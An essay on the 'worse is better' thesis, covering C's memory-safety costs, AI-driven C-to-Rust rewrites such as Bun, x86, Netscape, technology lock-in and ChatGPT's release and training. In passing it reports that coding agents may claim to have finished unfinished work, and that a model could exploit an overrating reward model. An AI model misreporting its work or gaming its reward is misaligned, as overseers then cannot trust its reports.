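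Vander Stoep also compares Rust with C and C++ in Android. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The ratio is 5,000, though Google claims only "more than 1000x". One bug is too few for a reliable estimate, and people have been searching the C code for much longer. But even if the true Rust rate were fifty times higher, it would still be a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

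Rust is also not a perfect repair. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several memory errors that a Microsoft team, using an AI scanning system, found in the code that comes with Rust. Much of that code relies on unsafe blocks, and some of the bugs could cause memory errors in programs that contained no unsafe code of their own.

The safer language also saved Google time. Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes and need about 20 percent fewer revisions. Google withdraws medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of that size. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by largely overlapping groups of programmers, so differences in size or in who wrote the code are unlikely to explain the results. Rust may still have an advantage because teams use it for newer, less tangled parts of the system. But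 it is hard to argue that C is now the quick option for new code at Google.

C therefore passes the test. It lacked the memory safety that Lisp had in 1989, and large companies have since spent a great deal to get it. That doesn't mean Lisp should have won, because users still wanted speed and small programs, and they moved in numbers only when a language offered both along with memory safety. But those demands don't justify every shortcut in C. Garbage collection would have been a heavy burden on the PDP-11, while storing each string's length at its start would have added very little overhead.

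### AI makes old code cheaper to replace

Writing new code in Rust doesn't fix the C code that companies already run, and rewriting that code by hand was usually too expensive. AI models were poor at it until recently. In *Translating C to Rust*, Larson (2025) reports a test on 100 C projects with human-written Rust interfaces and tests. The best model, OpenAI's o1, translated 15 percent of them successfully, or 37 percent when it could repair its mistakes. Later that year, *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) described a system whose failures were easy to fix. When a translation did not pass all its tests, developers finished it in 4.5 hours on average.

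By June 2026 AI agents could translate whole programs for the price of a laptop. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used agents to translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Each was 6,000 to 23,000 lines long. Their system first removes features from the C program one by one until almost nothing remains. It reduced a JavaScript interpreter, for example, to a program that could only print a fixed piece of text. The agents translate the reduced program and then restore the features in Rust, testing at every stage. Other agents check the work, because an agent may report that it has finished when it hasn't.

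Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. A person had to step in 1 to 11 times per translation, for about five minutes each time. Wang and colleagues also put 20 old security flaws back into the JavaScript interpreter before translating it, and the memory errors among them disappeared in Rust. All six translations passed every test the agents had been given, but only 62 to 92 percent of tests the agents had never seen. Most took about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long to run as the originals. For someone who depends on one of these programs, failing even 8 percent of new tests could be worse than a memory error that has never caused trouble.

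Bun is a much larger case. It was originally written in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he wrote the first version by himself in a year and could never have built so much in that time without Zig. Much as Gabriel's theory predicts, he used a simple language to get a useful program out early, then had to deal with memory leaks and crashes once millions of people were using it.

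In May 2026 Sumner had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. About 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the finished change, looked for reasons it was wrong. After 11 days, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000, or 31 cents a line, and thinks three engineers would have needed a year. The rewrite introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. Rust also made it easier to work on memory leaks. After more of that work, the new version ended up using 609 megabytes of memory in a test that built the same project 2,000 times, compared with 6,745 for the old version.

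Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model that did the work, so it had good reason to present the project favourably. But the Rust version has also been thoroughly tested in use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on it since June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, confirmed this by inspecting the copy on his computer. The first stable release of the new Bun came out by late August.

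Some Zig programmers think the price is misleading. In a forum thread about *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), one argues that a normal rewrite would have produced well-organised Rust, whereas Bun still has Zig's structure and changing that will take more money. Sumner agrees that this work remains. About 4 percent of the new code is in unsafe blocks, the same share as Android's, and he expects the figure to fall. Kelley, who created Zig, remembers Sumner in his early days with the language as someone who moved fast into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve. Haste may therefore explain some of Bun's errors better than Zig does, and Sumner himself says that other Zig users didn't have the same bugs.

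Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used C program for transferring data, is sceptical for a different reason. Two AI-written Rust versions of curl appeared in 2026, one reportedly costing $8,600. Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, replies that writing code once was never the hard part. The agents could write these versions because they had curl's code, its extensive documentation and thousands of tests, all of which came from years of use and feedback. Someone also has to maintain the new versions. Willison quotes the programmer James Shore, who argues that a team writing code twice as fast has to halve the cost of maintaining it or end up worse off.

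Stenberg's point fits Gabriel's theory quite well. Gabriel expected a popular product to attract experts who would improve it, and here popularity led to the tests and documentation that a machine could use to rebuild it. An obscure C program with few tests would be harder to rebuild. When Google used AI to replace giflib, an old C library for reading images, the team compared the two versions on large numbers of generated inputs, a method called differential fuzzing. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new library was as fast as the old one, but that people still had to supervise the work. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026), which used older models, also found that some classes of vulnerability survived translation to Rust.

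When code is easier to translate, projects are also less locked in to the language they started with. After the Bun rewrite, Willison quoted the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who said that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so". Hashimoto did not think this was especially good news for Rust, since Bun could now leave Rust just as easily. If he is right, choosing the wrong language matters much less in 2026 than it did in 1989.

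### What a shortcut costs its users

*Externalities in worse-is-better* also gives a simple way to compare the time a shortcut saves the developer with the time users lose. Suppose the shortcut saves the developer D hours once and adds d hours to each use of the program. After n uses, people have lost nd hours, so the shortcut has wasted more time than it saved once n is greater than D/d. If the developer saved 1,000 hours and each use takes one second longer, this happens after 3.6 million uses. A program that a million people use once a day gets there in less than four days.

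The loss can vary from use to use. A memory error that usually does nothing, but wastes an hour of somebody's time once in every 3,600 uses, also averages one second per use. And d can grow over time. Most early C programs ran on machines that few strangers could reach, so an overflow usually meant a crash. The same mistake did far more harm when those programs went on the internet, long after anyone could have included that harm in the calculation.

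Some problems of this kind outlast the reason for them. Meteorologists designed the METAR format for weather reports in 1968, when it was important to send as few characters as possible. Bandwidth is no longer scarce, but American pilots still have to learn the abbreviations because the format is now an international standard.

The careful product, though, would have come out later and might have had far fewer users, as the Stanford page accepts. Say each use of the careful program saves a person b hours compared with having no program, and each use of the hasty one saves b − d. If the careful program gets only a fraction f of the hasty one's uses, it saves less time in total whenever f is below 1 − d/b. Suppose the careful program saves a minute per use and the shortcut wastes a second of that. The careful program then needs at least 59/60 of the hasty one's uses, or about 98 percent. If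 its late release leaves it with fewer, people would have been better off with the shortcut, even before counting the developer's 1,000 hours.

This is a strong argument for releasing early when the flaw is small and people have nothing else to use. It is weaker when they could use another product, because they lose much less by waiting. It fails for any flaw whose average harm exceeds the benefit, as a serious security hole's might. It also counts everybody's hours equally, which the developer has no reason to do, because the developer keeps all of D and bears little of nd unless users complain or leave.

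The sum changes again if the developer releases early and spends R hours fixing the flaw after m uses, because users then lose md hours instead of nd. AI translation reduces R, which makes it more attractive to release first and repair later. Users still lose the hours before the repair, and somebody still has to decide to pay for it. Sumner says that without AI his team would never have rewritten Bun and would have kept fixing its bugs one at a time.

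Anthropic had a reason to pay because its product ran on Bun and suffered from Bun's errors. Many C libraries have no such owner. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says AI translation has become good enough that human review is now the main bottleneck. But it argues that market forces alone won't repair the libraries everyone depends on, because those libraries have very little money for security. Some of the money is coming from the government. DARPA, which paid Berkeley to extend Unix around 1980, now has a programme called TRACTOR that aims to translate all C code into Rust automatically.

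## x86 processors and the Netscape browser: compatibility and early arrival

Unix and C were simple, early and needed few computing resources, so we can't tell from their success which of these mattered most. The x86 processors found in most personal computers are a better test. Intel sold the first one in 1978, and although the design was more complicated than its main rivals by the 1990s, it still beat them.

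In *What "Worse is Better vs The Right Thing" is really about*, the programmer Yossi Kreinin (2012) uses this case to argue that Gabriel gave his two styles the right names but the wrong definitions. Kreinin thinks competition forces products to be less than perfect, and that the market determines which quality matters most. Unix won because it was simple, x86 because it ran people's existing software, and the Netscape browser because it came out fast.

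### A complicated winner

A processor's instruction set is the list of elementary commands it can carry out, such as adding two numbers. A program compiled for one instruction set won't run on a processor built for another. Intel extended its x86 instruction set many times, and the commands vary in length from one to fifteen bytes, so the processor has to work out where each one ends. In the 1980s, several companies and universities promoted RISC ("reduced instruction set computer"), a cleaner approach with fewer, more uniform commands, which make a fast processor easier to design. RISC was therefore simpler to implement, and by Gabriel's 1989 argument it should have had the advantage.

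Bob Colwell led the design of Intel's P6 processor in the early 1990s. He had come from Multiflow, a failing company with a clean design of its own, and some of his friends thought he was "either masochistic or irrational" to join an x86 project. In a memoir that Kreinin quotes, Colwell agrees that simpler is better when all else is equal. But his team could borrow nearly all of RISC's technical advantages. Circuits inside the P6 break each x86 command into smaller, more uniform steps. This took extra engineering and a larger piece of silicon, which used more power, but a desktop computer was easy to cool. Production cost depended far more on how many chips a company sold, and Intel sold many more because buyers wanted to run the software they already had.

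High sales volume also spreads the cost of design over more chips. If Intel spent $1 billion designing a complicated processor and sold 50 million of them, the design would cost $20 per chip. A RISC company that spent $200 million on a simpler design and sold 1 million chips would have a design cost of $200 per chip.

The early history of x86 fits Gabriel's theory better than the later history does. Intel started the first x86 processor, the 8086, as a stopgap while its engineers worked on a far more ambitious design, the iAPX 432. The 432 came out in 1981, late and slow, and it failed. That same year IBM launched its personal computer, which used a version of the 8086. So x86 first won as a modest, quickly built product and became complicated later. Kreinin's example shows that a product can keep winning without staying simple, but simplicity may still have helped x86 at the start.

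In 2001 Intel released Itanium, a processor with a new, cleaner instruction set, but it ran old x86 programs slowly. Intel's rival AMD responded in 2003 with an extended version of x86 that ran old programs at full speed, and Intel soon copied the extension. Itanium lost even though Intel had more money and more factories than AMD, so compatibility is the most likely reason.

Compatibility mattered much less in phones, because buyers had no x86 programs to bring with them. Kreinin notes that by 2012 ARM, a RISC design from Britain, was winning easily in phones and tablets, which have small batteries and no room for a fan. Almost every smartphone now uses ARM. In 2020 Apple began moving its Macs from x86 to ARM as well, and supplied a program called Rosetta 2 that translated old software automatically. Buyers could see the flaw in x86 from its heat and battery life, and they switched once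 they could do so without losing their software.

Kreinin's version of the thesis covers more cases than Gabriel's but is harder to refute, because if competition can favour simplicity, compatibility, speed or anything else, no outcome counts against it. Waldo's idea that buyers simply chose the better product has the same problem. Kreinin is more interested in why programmers disagree. He contrasts Linus Torvalds, who believes that trial and error under competition produces better designs than anyone could plan, with the computer scientist Alan Kay, who thinks deadlines and competitors make people implement one part of a big idea and miss the rest. Someone could hold either view and still accept that x86 won because of its software, so the useful question is how much an existing base of users is worth.

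### How a lead can outweigh quality

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that when each technology improves as more people adopt it, chance events can lock a market into one that is not the best. Four leading journals had rejected the paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

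Take two designs, A with a quality of 6 and B with a quality of 9. Every 1,000 existing users add one point of value, because they attract software, repair shops and people who can answer questions. If a people already use A and b people use B, a new buyer prefers A when

6 + a/1,000 > 9 + b/1,000,

which is true when a − b is more than 3,000. The lead that A needs is the gap in quality divided by the value each user adds. If A has 4,000 users and B has none, the next buyer gets 10 points from A and only 9 from B, so buying A is sensible. But if those 4,000 people had bought B, the next buyer would get 13.

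Everyone in this example prefers B at the start, so A needs a lead to win. It could arrive first and sell 3,001 copies before B exists. If buyers have different tastes, it could also gain a lead by luck, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a summary of the theory, describes. Suppose half the buyers rate A three points higher, the other half rate B three points higher, and they arrive in random order. Each buys their own favourite until one design leads by more than 3,000 users, and from then on everybody buys the leader. If the designs start level, each has an even chance of winning. If A starts 1,000 users ahead, its chance rises to two in three.

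Luck matters less in this model than people often suppose, and it matters most where each extra user adds a lot of value. If 51 percent of buyers favour B and the two designs start level, B is practically certain to win, because A would need a lead of 3,000 and is very unlikely to get one by chance. But if every ten users add a point, A needs a lead of only 31, and it wins about 22 percent of the time.

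The result also depends on whether people can switch. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the theory, assumed that buyers choose once and keep what they bought. Suppose instead that switching is free, and that a design's value to its users depends on how many people use it now. If A leads by 2,000, its users will move to B along with the new buyers, and the lead will vanish. If A leads by 4,000, nobody will move alone, because that person would lose a point. But if all of A's users moved together, each would gain three points. Moving together would be worthwhile as long as switching cost each of them less than three points, though somebody would have to organise it.

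If people can use both designs at once, A's lead stops mattering. An A user who adds B gets B's better quality and keeps the benefit of A's users. The gain is at least three points, minus the drawbacks of running a second product, whether A leads by 4,000 users or 4 million. Once most of A's users also have B, few people need A.

Extra users can also stop adding value. If they do so after the first 2,000, A is never worth more than 8 and B always wins. Arthur accepts that two technologies can share a market when their returns level off.

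In the 1990s, RISC computers generally couldn't run x86 programs at a useful speed, so Intel had the full advantage of its lead. Rosetta 2 later let Macs with RISC processors run x86 programs well enough that Intel's lead hardly mattered to Mac owners. Web browsers are different because anyone can install two and open the same pages in both.

### Netscape ships in six months

Jamie Zawinski, who had first spread Gabriel's essay by e-mail, left Lucid to work on the Netscape browser. Some of Netscape's founders had written Mosaic, an earlier browser, at the University of Illinois, and they expected somebody else to see the same opportunity. Zawinski remembered that the team would finish "in six months or we were going to die trying", and they dropped features to meet the deadline. In the interview Kreinin quotes, he says that much of the code "wasn't very good because it was done very fast",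 but that shipping was what mattered.

Netscape Navigator came out in December 1994 and soon had most of the market. In his slides from a year or two later, Gabriel counts 38 million copies of it, compared with 30 million of Microsoft Excel and 21 million of Microsoft Word. He finds this hard to explain by quality, because Navigator displayed text and pictures crudely, depended on a slow network that often failed, and couldn't search for anything by itself. Gabriel thinks people used it because exploring the web was fun, like playing the computer game Myst. Businesses found serious uses for the web later, when millions of people already knew how to use it.

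Microsoft released its browser, Internet Explorer, in August 1995, using code licensed from the Mosaic project's commercial partner. The early versions were poor, but Microsoft gave the browser away, while Netscape charged businesses for Navigator. Microsoft soon included Explorer with Windows, which ran on most of the world's personal computers. It also made deals with computer makers and America Online (AOL), then the largest internet provider, to distribute Explorer to their customers. By 1997 many reviewers considered Explorer at least as good as Navigator, and it overtook Navigator in use around the end of 1998. AOL bought Netscape. In 2001 an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly through how it promoted Explorer.

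Netscape's rushed code also hurt the company, though probably not enough to decide its contest with Microsoft. In 1998 its programmers gave up on the old code and started again, and Netscape released no major new version between June 1997 and November 2000. Microsoft had overtaken it well before that gap ended, so the rewrite mainly deprived Netscape of its chance to recover.

Explorer's later history does not fit well with Gabriel's view that popularity brings repair. Microsoft had about nine-tenths of the market when it released version 6 in 2001, but it waited five years to release the next major version. Users complained about security holes, and web designers had to work around the browser's faults. Much of the pressure to improve came from a rival. Netscape had published its code in 1998, and the rewritten version became Firefox, which appeared in 2004 and won over many Explorer users.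 Google released Chrome in 2008, and by about 2012 it was the world's most popular browser. Netscape, Explorer and Chrome had each led the market in less than twenty years, as the example would suggest for a product that people can use alongside its rivals. Microsoft could use its control of Windows to gain users, but they could still install another browser.

### Did the standard lock-in stories happen?

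Some economists doubt that lock-in to an inferior product happens outside of models. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that are often confused. The first is that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. The second is that people later regret the choice, although nobody could have known better at the time. The third is that people knew, or could have known, of a better choice worth its cost, but did not make it. Only the third would be an avoidable market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis say nobody has convincingly documented a case of it.

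They also think Arthur's model leaves out people who could make money by breaking the lock-in. If a company owns design B and design A leads by 4,000 users, the company can pay the next buyer one point to make up the difference. Each sale shrinks A's lead, so the payments shrink too, and after 1,000 sales buyers prefer B without any payment. The company has spent about 500 points, which it can recover from later buyers, who each get more from B than from A. But if A leads by 100,000, the same method costs about 4.7 million points, and A's owner can offer payments as well, so a rival has to act early. B also needs an owner, and nobody owned the C language the way a company owns a patented cassette.

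Video recorders are a favourite example of lock-in, but Liebowitz and Margolis argue persuasively that VHS, the better product for most people's purposes, overcame Betamax's early lead. Sony put Betamax on sale in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines reached American shops in the summer of 1977 and outsold Betamax within months. This contradicts Arthur's account, in which the two formats came out at about the same time and luck eventually tipped the market to VHS. The formats were technically very similar, but a VHS cassette was larger and held more tape. When Beta could record for two hours, VHS could record for four, and when Beta reached five hours, VHS reached eight. There is also little support for the belief, which Waldo shared, that Beta had a better picture. Of four reviews in an American consumer magazine, two preferred the VHS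 picture, one preferred Beta's and one found no difference.

The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined lock-in so narrowly that it could hardly exist, because rational people will make a change if everyone knows it would leave them better off after paying all the costs of arranging it. David, whose account of the QWERTY keyboard had made the subject famous, uses "lock-in" for any stable position that a market can't leave without some outside event. Such a position may be good or bad. People may stay in a bad one because moving everyone at once would cost too much, and that cost is still a loss if a different initial choice would have avoided it.

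David adds that people usually patch a bad choice before it becomes a disaster, and that economists count the patches as progress. His example is the money spent fixing old software that would have malfunctioned in 2000. He argues that some of that spending was the deferred cost of "regrettable decisions made in haste to be remedied at leisure".

David's reply seems right about costs, and it describes C well. Liebowitz and Margolis could fairly say that choosing C wasn't an avoidable mistake, since its dangers were hard to foresee, but companies have still had to pay for the repairs. But David's definition makes lock-in easy to find without showing how often it does serious harm, which is easier to judge by looking at many markets.

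### Do the first products win?

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) is the largest study of early arrival among these sources. Earlier research had found that pioneers ended up with about 30 percent of their markets. Much of that research relied on a database in which companies described themselves, and 52 percent said they were pioneers. The database also left out companies that had gone out of business.

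Golder and Tellis defined a market pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new product category. They covered 50 categories and about 500 brands, from soap to personal computers. To avoid relying on the winners' memories, they searched 450 articles and 125 books for evidence from the time each market was forming. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's the "pioneer in restaurant franchising", though a modern reader would probably think of McDonald's.

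Golder and Tellis could identify the pioneer in 36 of the categories, and all their main figures come from those. They found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under the original brand. Pioneers had an average market share of 10 percent in 1990, counting failures as zero, and the survivors averaged 19 percent. Only four of the 36, or 11 percent, still led their markets. They had deliberately included categories with famous pioneers or very stable leaders, so a random selection might have looked worse for pioneers.

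Golder and Tellis found that what they call early leaders, the companies with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly, did better. Only 8 percent of them failed, 53 percent still led, and their average share was 28 percent. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Chux disposable nappies, for instance, went on sale in 1950, but Procter & Gamble entered in 1961 and came to dominate the market.

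This comparison is partly circular, because an early leader has by definition already beaten its rivals once, while a pioneer only had to enter the market first. The figures therefore don't prove that waiting improves a company's chances, but they do show that being first gives much weaker protection than the earlier surveys suggested.

Most of the 36 products, such as chocolate and razors, also don't become more useful as more people buy them, whereas Arthur's theory concerns products that do. Video recorders, fax machines, personal computers, telephones and video games fit the theory better, but the pioneer still led only in telephones. That pioneer, Bell, gained control of the market after settling a patent dispute by agreeing to pay Western Union a fifth of its revenue for 17 years. Five cases are too few for a statistic, but they offer no sign that network effects protect pioneers.

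Later work points the same way. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) report that in 19 markets for hardware, software and services, better products usually took the lead within three to five years of entering, sometimes with the help of network effects. Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, called their evidence on software compelling, despite a substantial body of theory in which network effects can keep better products out. In laboratory markets run by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, players always ended up on the better platform, according to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university at the time. Other experimenters have found that players do worse when the inferior platform starts with a monopoly. All these studies measure only the quality that people could judge at the time, so they can't settle what happens when a flaw stays hidden for years.

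This is consistent with Gabriel's argument, which requires the winner to arrive before the careful alternative, not before every other product. The careful alternative may itself come years after the pioneer. Neither C nor Navigator was the first of its kind, but both were early leaders in Golder and Tellis's sense. Nearly half of early leaders also lose their position, as Navigator did. Gabriel lists "first-to-market wins" among the common mistakes in business, and takes his example from an article about Golder and Tellis's study. Ampex charged about $50,000 for an early video recorder in 1956, and Japanese companies spent 20 years working towards one that cost $500. Being cheap enough for ordinary buyers mattered more than being first, as it had for Unix.

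### Gabriel turns the thesis into a checklist

That discussion comes from *Models of Software Acceptance*, the slide presentation in which Gabriel tried to make his theory practical. He argues that companies should pick technology that has been out of the laboratory for at least ten years, preferably after somebody else has failed to sell it. They should build a minimal product quickly and attach it to some change in how people live or work. Markets bring improvement, he says, but "at the slowest possible rate", and they punish companies that try to go faster.

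He then scored four programming languages on 23 points. They were Lisp, Smalltalk (a language from Xerox's research centre), C++ and Java, which Sun Microsystems had released in 1995. Gabriel gave each point a tick or a cross but didn't add them up. The totals are as follows:

| | Lisp | Smalltalk | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of technology (5) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Design (5) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
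| Implementation (3) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Environment (3) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Special needs of a language (7) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total (23) | 9 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Gabriel's verdict | Wasted a great chance | Now marginal | Perhaps only a niche | A sure thing becoming a loss |

Gabriel concluded that C++ might not "get beyond niche acceptance in the long run", a verdict he called a surprise. He thought the language had "most of the right stuff" but had come too early and had no cultural change of its own to attach to. Java had the web behind it, a change he considered unprecedented in size. But he thought Sun's managers were spoiling it by trying to do the right thing, and he expected Microsoft to win that market because it had more money.

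Both forecasts were wrong, though Gabriel had hedged them, with a "maybe" for C++ and a remark that the jury was still out on Java. C++ and Java have been among the most widely used languages for most of the past thirty years. In 2025 both were in the top five of the TIOBE index, which ranks languages by how many results search engines find for them and so measures attention more than use. Both also rank far above Lisp and Smalltalk in surveys of working programmers. Few web pages now run Java, which was the role Gabriel had in mind for it, but it became a standard language for company servers and Android apps.

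His forecast for Netscape was more accurate. He wrote that it had attracted "a mass of users" without building a mass market, and that it lacked the capital to withstand Microsoft. That was largely what happened. But he based the forecast on Microsoft's money and monopoly, and it had little to do with simple design.

The ticks matched the outcome better than the verdicts did, putting C++ and Java well ahead of Lisp and Smalltalk. This hardly counts as a successful prediction, because Gabriel already knew that Lisp and Smalltalk were failing when he scored them. Many of the answers were also matters of opinion. He took two points off Java for being "too elegant", and he gave the Lisp of 1989 a cross for speed, though his own essay that year had shown it to be about as fast as C on three benchmarks.

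The larger problem is that the theory doesn't specify how much each point counts. In 1989 and 1992, Gabriel used worse is better to predict that C++ would win. A few years later he used a longer version of the same theory to predict that it might not. C++ hadn't changed enough to explain the difference. He had given more weight to cultural change and less to speed and similarity to C, and the theory allowed either choice. To test it properly, someone would have to set the weights first and then score products whose success was still uncertain, which was true of only two of Gabriel's four languages.

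## ChatGPT and the chatbots that rivals held back

In the autumn of 2022, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a chatbot that the public could not use. All three ran on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI, a San Francisco company that began as a nonprofit research lab in 2015, released its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November. Google and Anthropic released theirs in March 2023, when ChatGPT already had tens of millions of users.

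ChatGPT's release looks like the contest Gabriel described, in which a hasty product reaches the market before more careful ones. It is a cleaner test than Unix against ITS, because nobody ever tried to sell ITS. Google and Anthropic could have released chatbots earlier but decided to wait, and both have explained why.

### Who waited, and why

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once publicly available systems had nearly caught up. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had worried that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

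Google had announced its chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but offered the public only limited demonstrations. Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google was losing its competitive edge, CNBC (2022) reported. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, the company worried that its system would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Google's leaders said it had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". But Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told the meeting that the company was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", according to Entrepreneur.

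Most of these reasons concern harm to Google. Gizmodo explained that a bad chatbot could make people trust Google's other products less, whereas a start-up had little to lose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) traces the big companies' nervousness to embarrassments like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users taught it to post racist messages. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for them.

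The same wrong answer would therefore have harmed Google more than OpenAI, so Google had a reason to wait even if it cared no more about users than OpenAI did. Its fears proved realistic in February 2023, when an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot it was about to release, contained an error about a space telescope and the company's market value fell by about $100 billion.

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" that would help it learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. In the MIT Technology Review article *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven confirms that people inside the company saw it this way and did not expect a great success. But Roose (2023) describes a second motive in the New York Times column *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-4, a much stronger model, and planned to release it early in 2023.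 In mid-November, some executives began to worry that rivals would release chatbots first. They told employees to prepare an older, unreleased chatbot in two weeks, and the employees finished in thirteen days. Some feared that the company was rushing out an unfinished product, according to *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*.

One of the careful alternatives to ChatGPT was OpenAI's own GPT-4. OpenAI released the weaker system first, collected feedback, and then released the stronger one in March 2023, which is close to what Gabriel advised.

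Being early wasn't enough. Roose mentions that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot came out months before ChatGPT and flopped. Meta also withdrew Galactica, another language model, after three days. Gabriel's 1989 essay left out failures like these. In Golder and Tellis's terms, ChatGPT was an early leader rather than a pioneer, and it must have had some advantage over Meta's systems besides timing.

### How human feedback made chatbots usable

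Part of that advantage probably came from the way OpenAI trained it. A language model continues a text in a likely way, which isn't always what the user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A user asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories. That is a sensible continuation, since a page with one writing exercise often has others. GPT-3 could write stories, so this was misalignment rather than a lack of ability.

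Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests. The model learned to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests in all.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A second model, called the reward model, learned to give answers scores that matched the rankings.
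3. The language model answered about 31,000 requests and adjusted itself to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The scores work rather like chess ratings. If answer A has a score of a and answer B a score of b, the reward model predicts that a contractor will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal scores give each answer an even chance. A one-point lead gives A a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88 percent. Ranking nine answers collects such data efficiently because it supplies 36 pairs to learn from. The third step also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step. Without this penalty, it could learn to write strange answers that the reward model overrates.

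Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. Giving GPT-3 some examples of what to do reduced this to 71 percent. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the request, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

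Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the contractors preferred InstructGPT simply because they had helped train it. They hired other contractors who had produced none of the training data, and this second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

For the largest model, this training took less than 2 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, though OpenAI also had to pay the contractors. Leaving it out would have saved little and made the product much worse to use. The designers of early Unix, by contrast, kept their system small by leaving other programmers to handle interrupted system calls.

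Ouyang and colleagues also considered that aligning a model better could make it less capable, a loss they call an "alignment tax". They warn that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption" because people would choose more capable models that were not aligned, which is Gabriel's reasoning applied to AI safety. Their first version lost some ability on standard tests of reading and translation, but they recovered most of it by mixing ordinary next-word prediction back into the training. On users' everyday requests, the tax was negative, meaning that alignment made the model more capable.

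### Was ChatGPT the less aligned product?

ChatGPT was better aligned than the models OpenAI had already released. The company trained it in nearly the same way as InstructGPT, but added conversations to the training data. When somebody asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to America in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506.

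It's harder to say how ChatGPT compared with its unreleased rivals, because outsiders could not test them. DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, had also trained a chatbot, Sparrow, using human feedback. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* notes that Sparrow, unlike ChatGPT, could look up current information on the internet, which might have made it more accurate. LaMDA, however, probably shared ChatGPT's worst fault, giving plausible but wrong answers, since Google's leaders cited this as a reason for not releasing it. Google may simply have had a higher standard for releasing chatbots.

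OpenAI did loosen one kind of safeguard on purpose. Roose reports that some of its executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, found the restrictions on its image generator DALL-E 2 heavy-handed. OpenAI gave ChatGPT more freedom to discuss politics, sex and religion. Whether that made ChatGPT less aligned depends on whose wishes count, since a user who wants a frank answer would call it an improvement.

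A more basic limit of human feedback is that it mainly corrects faults the raters notice. OpenAI admitted at the launch that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and that its training included no source of truth to check them against. It also found ChatGPT too wordy, partly because raters preferred longer answers that looked thorough. A rater who misses a confident mistake may reward it, and users choosing between chatbots can miss it too, so competition won't necessarily correct it.

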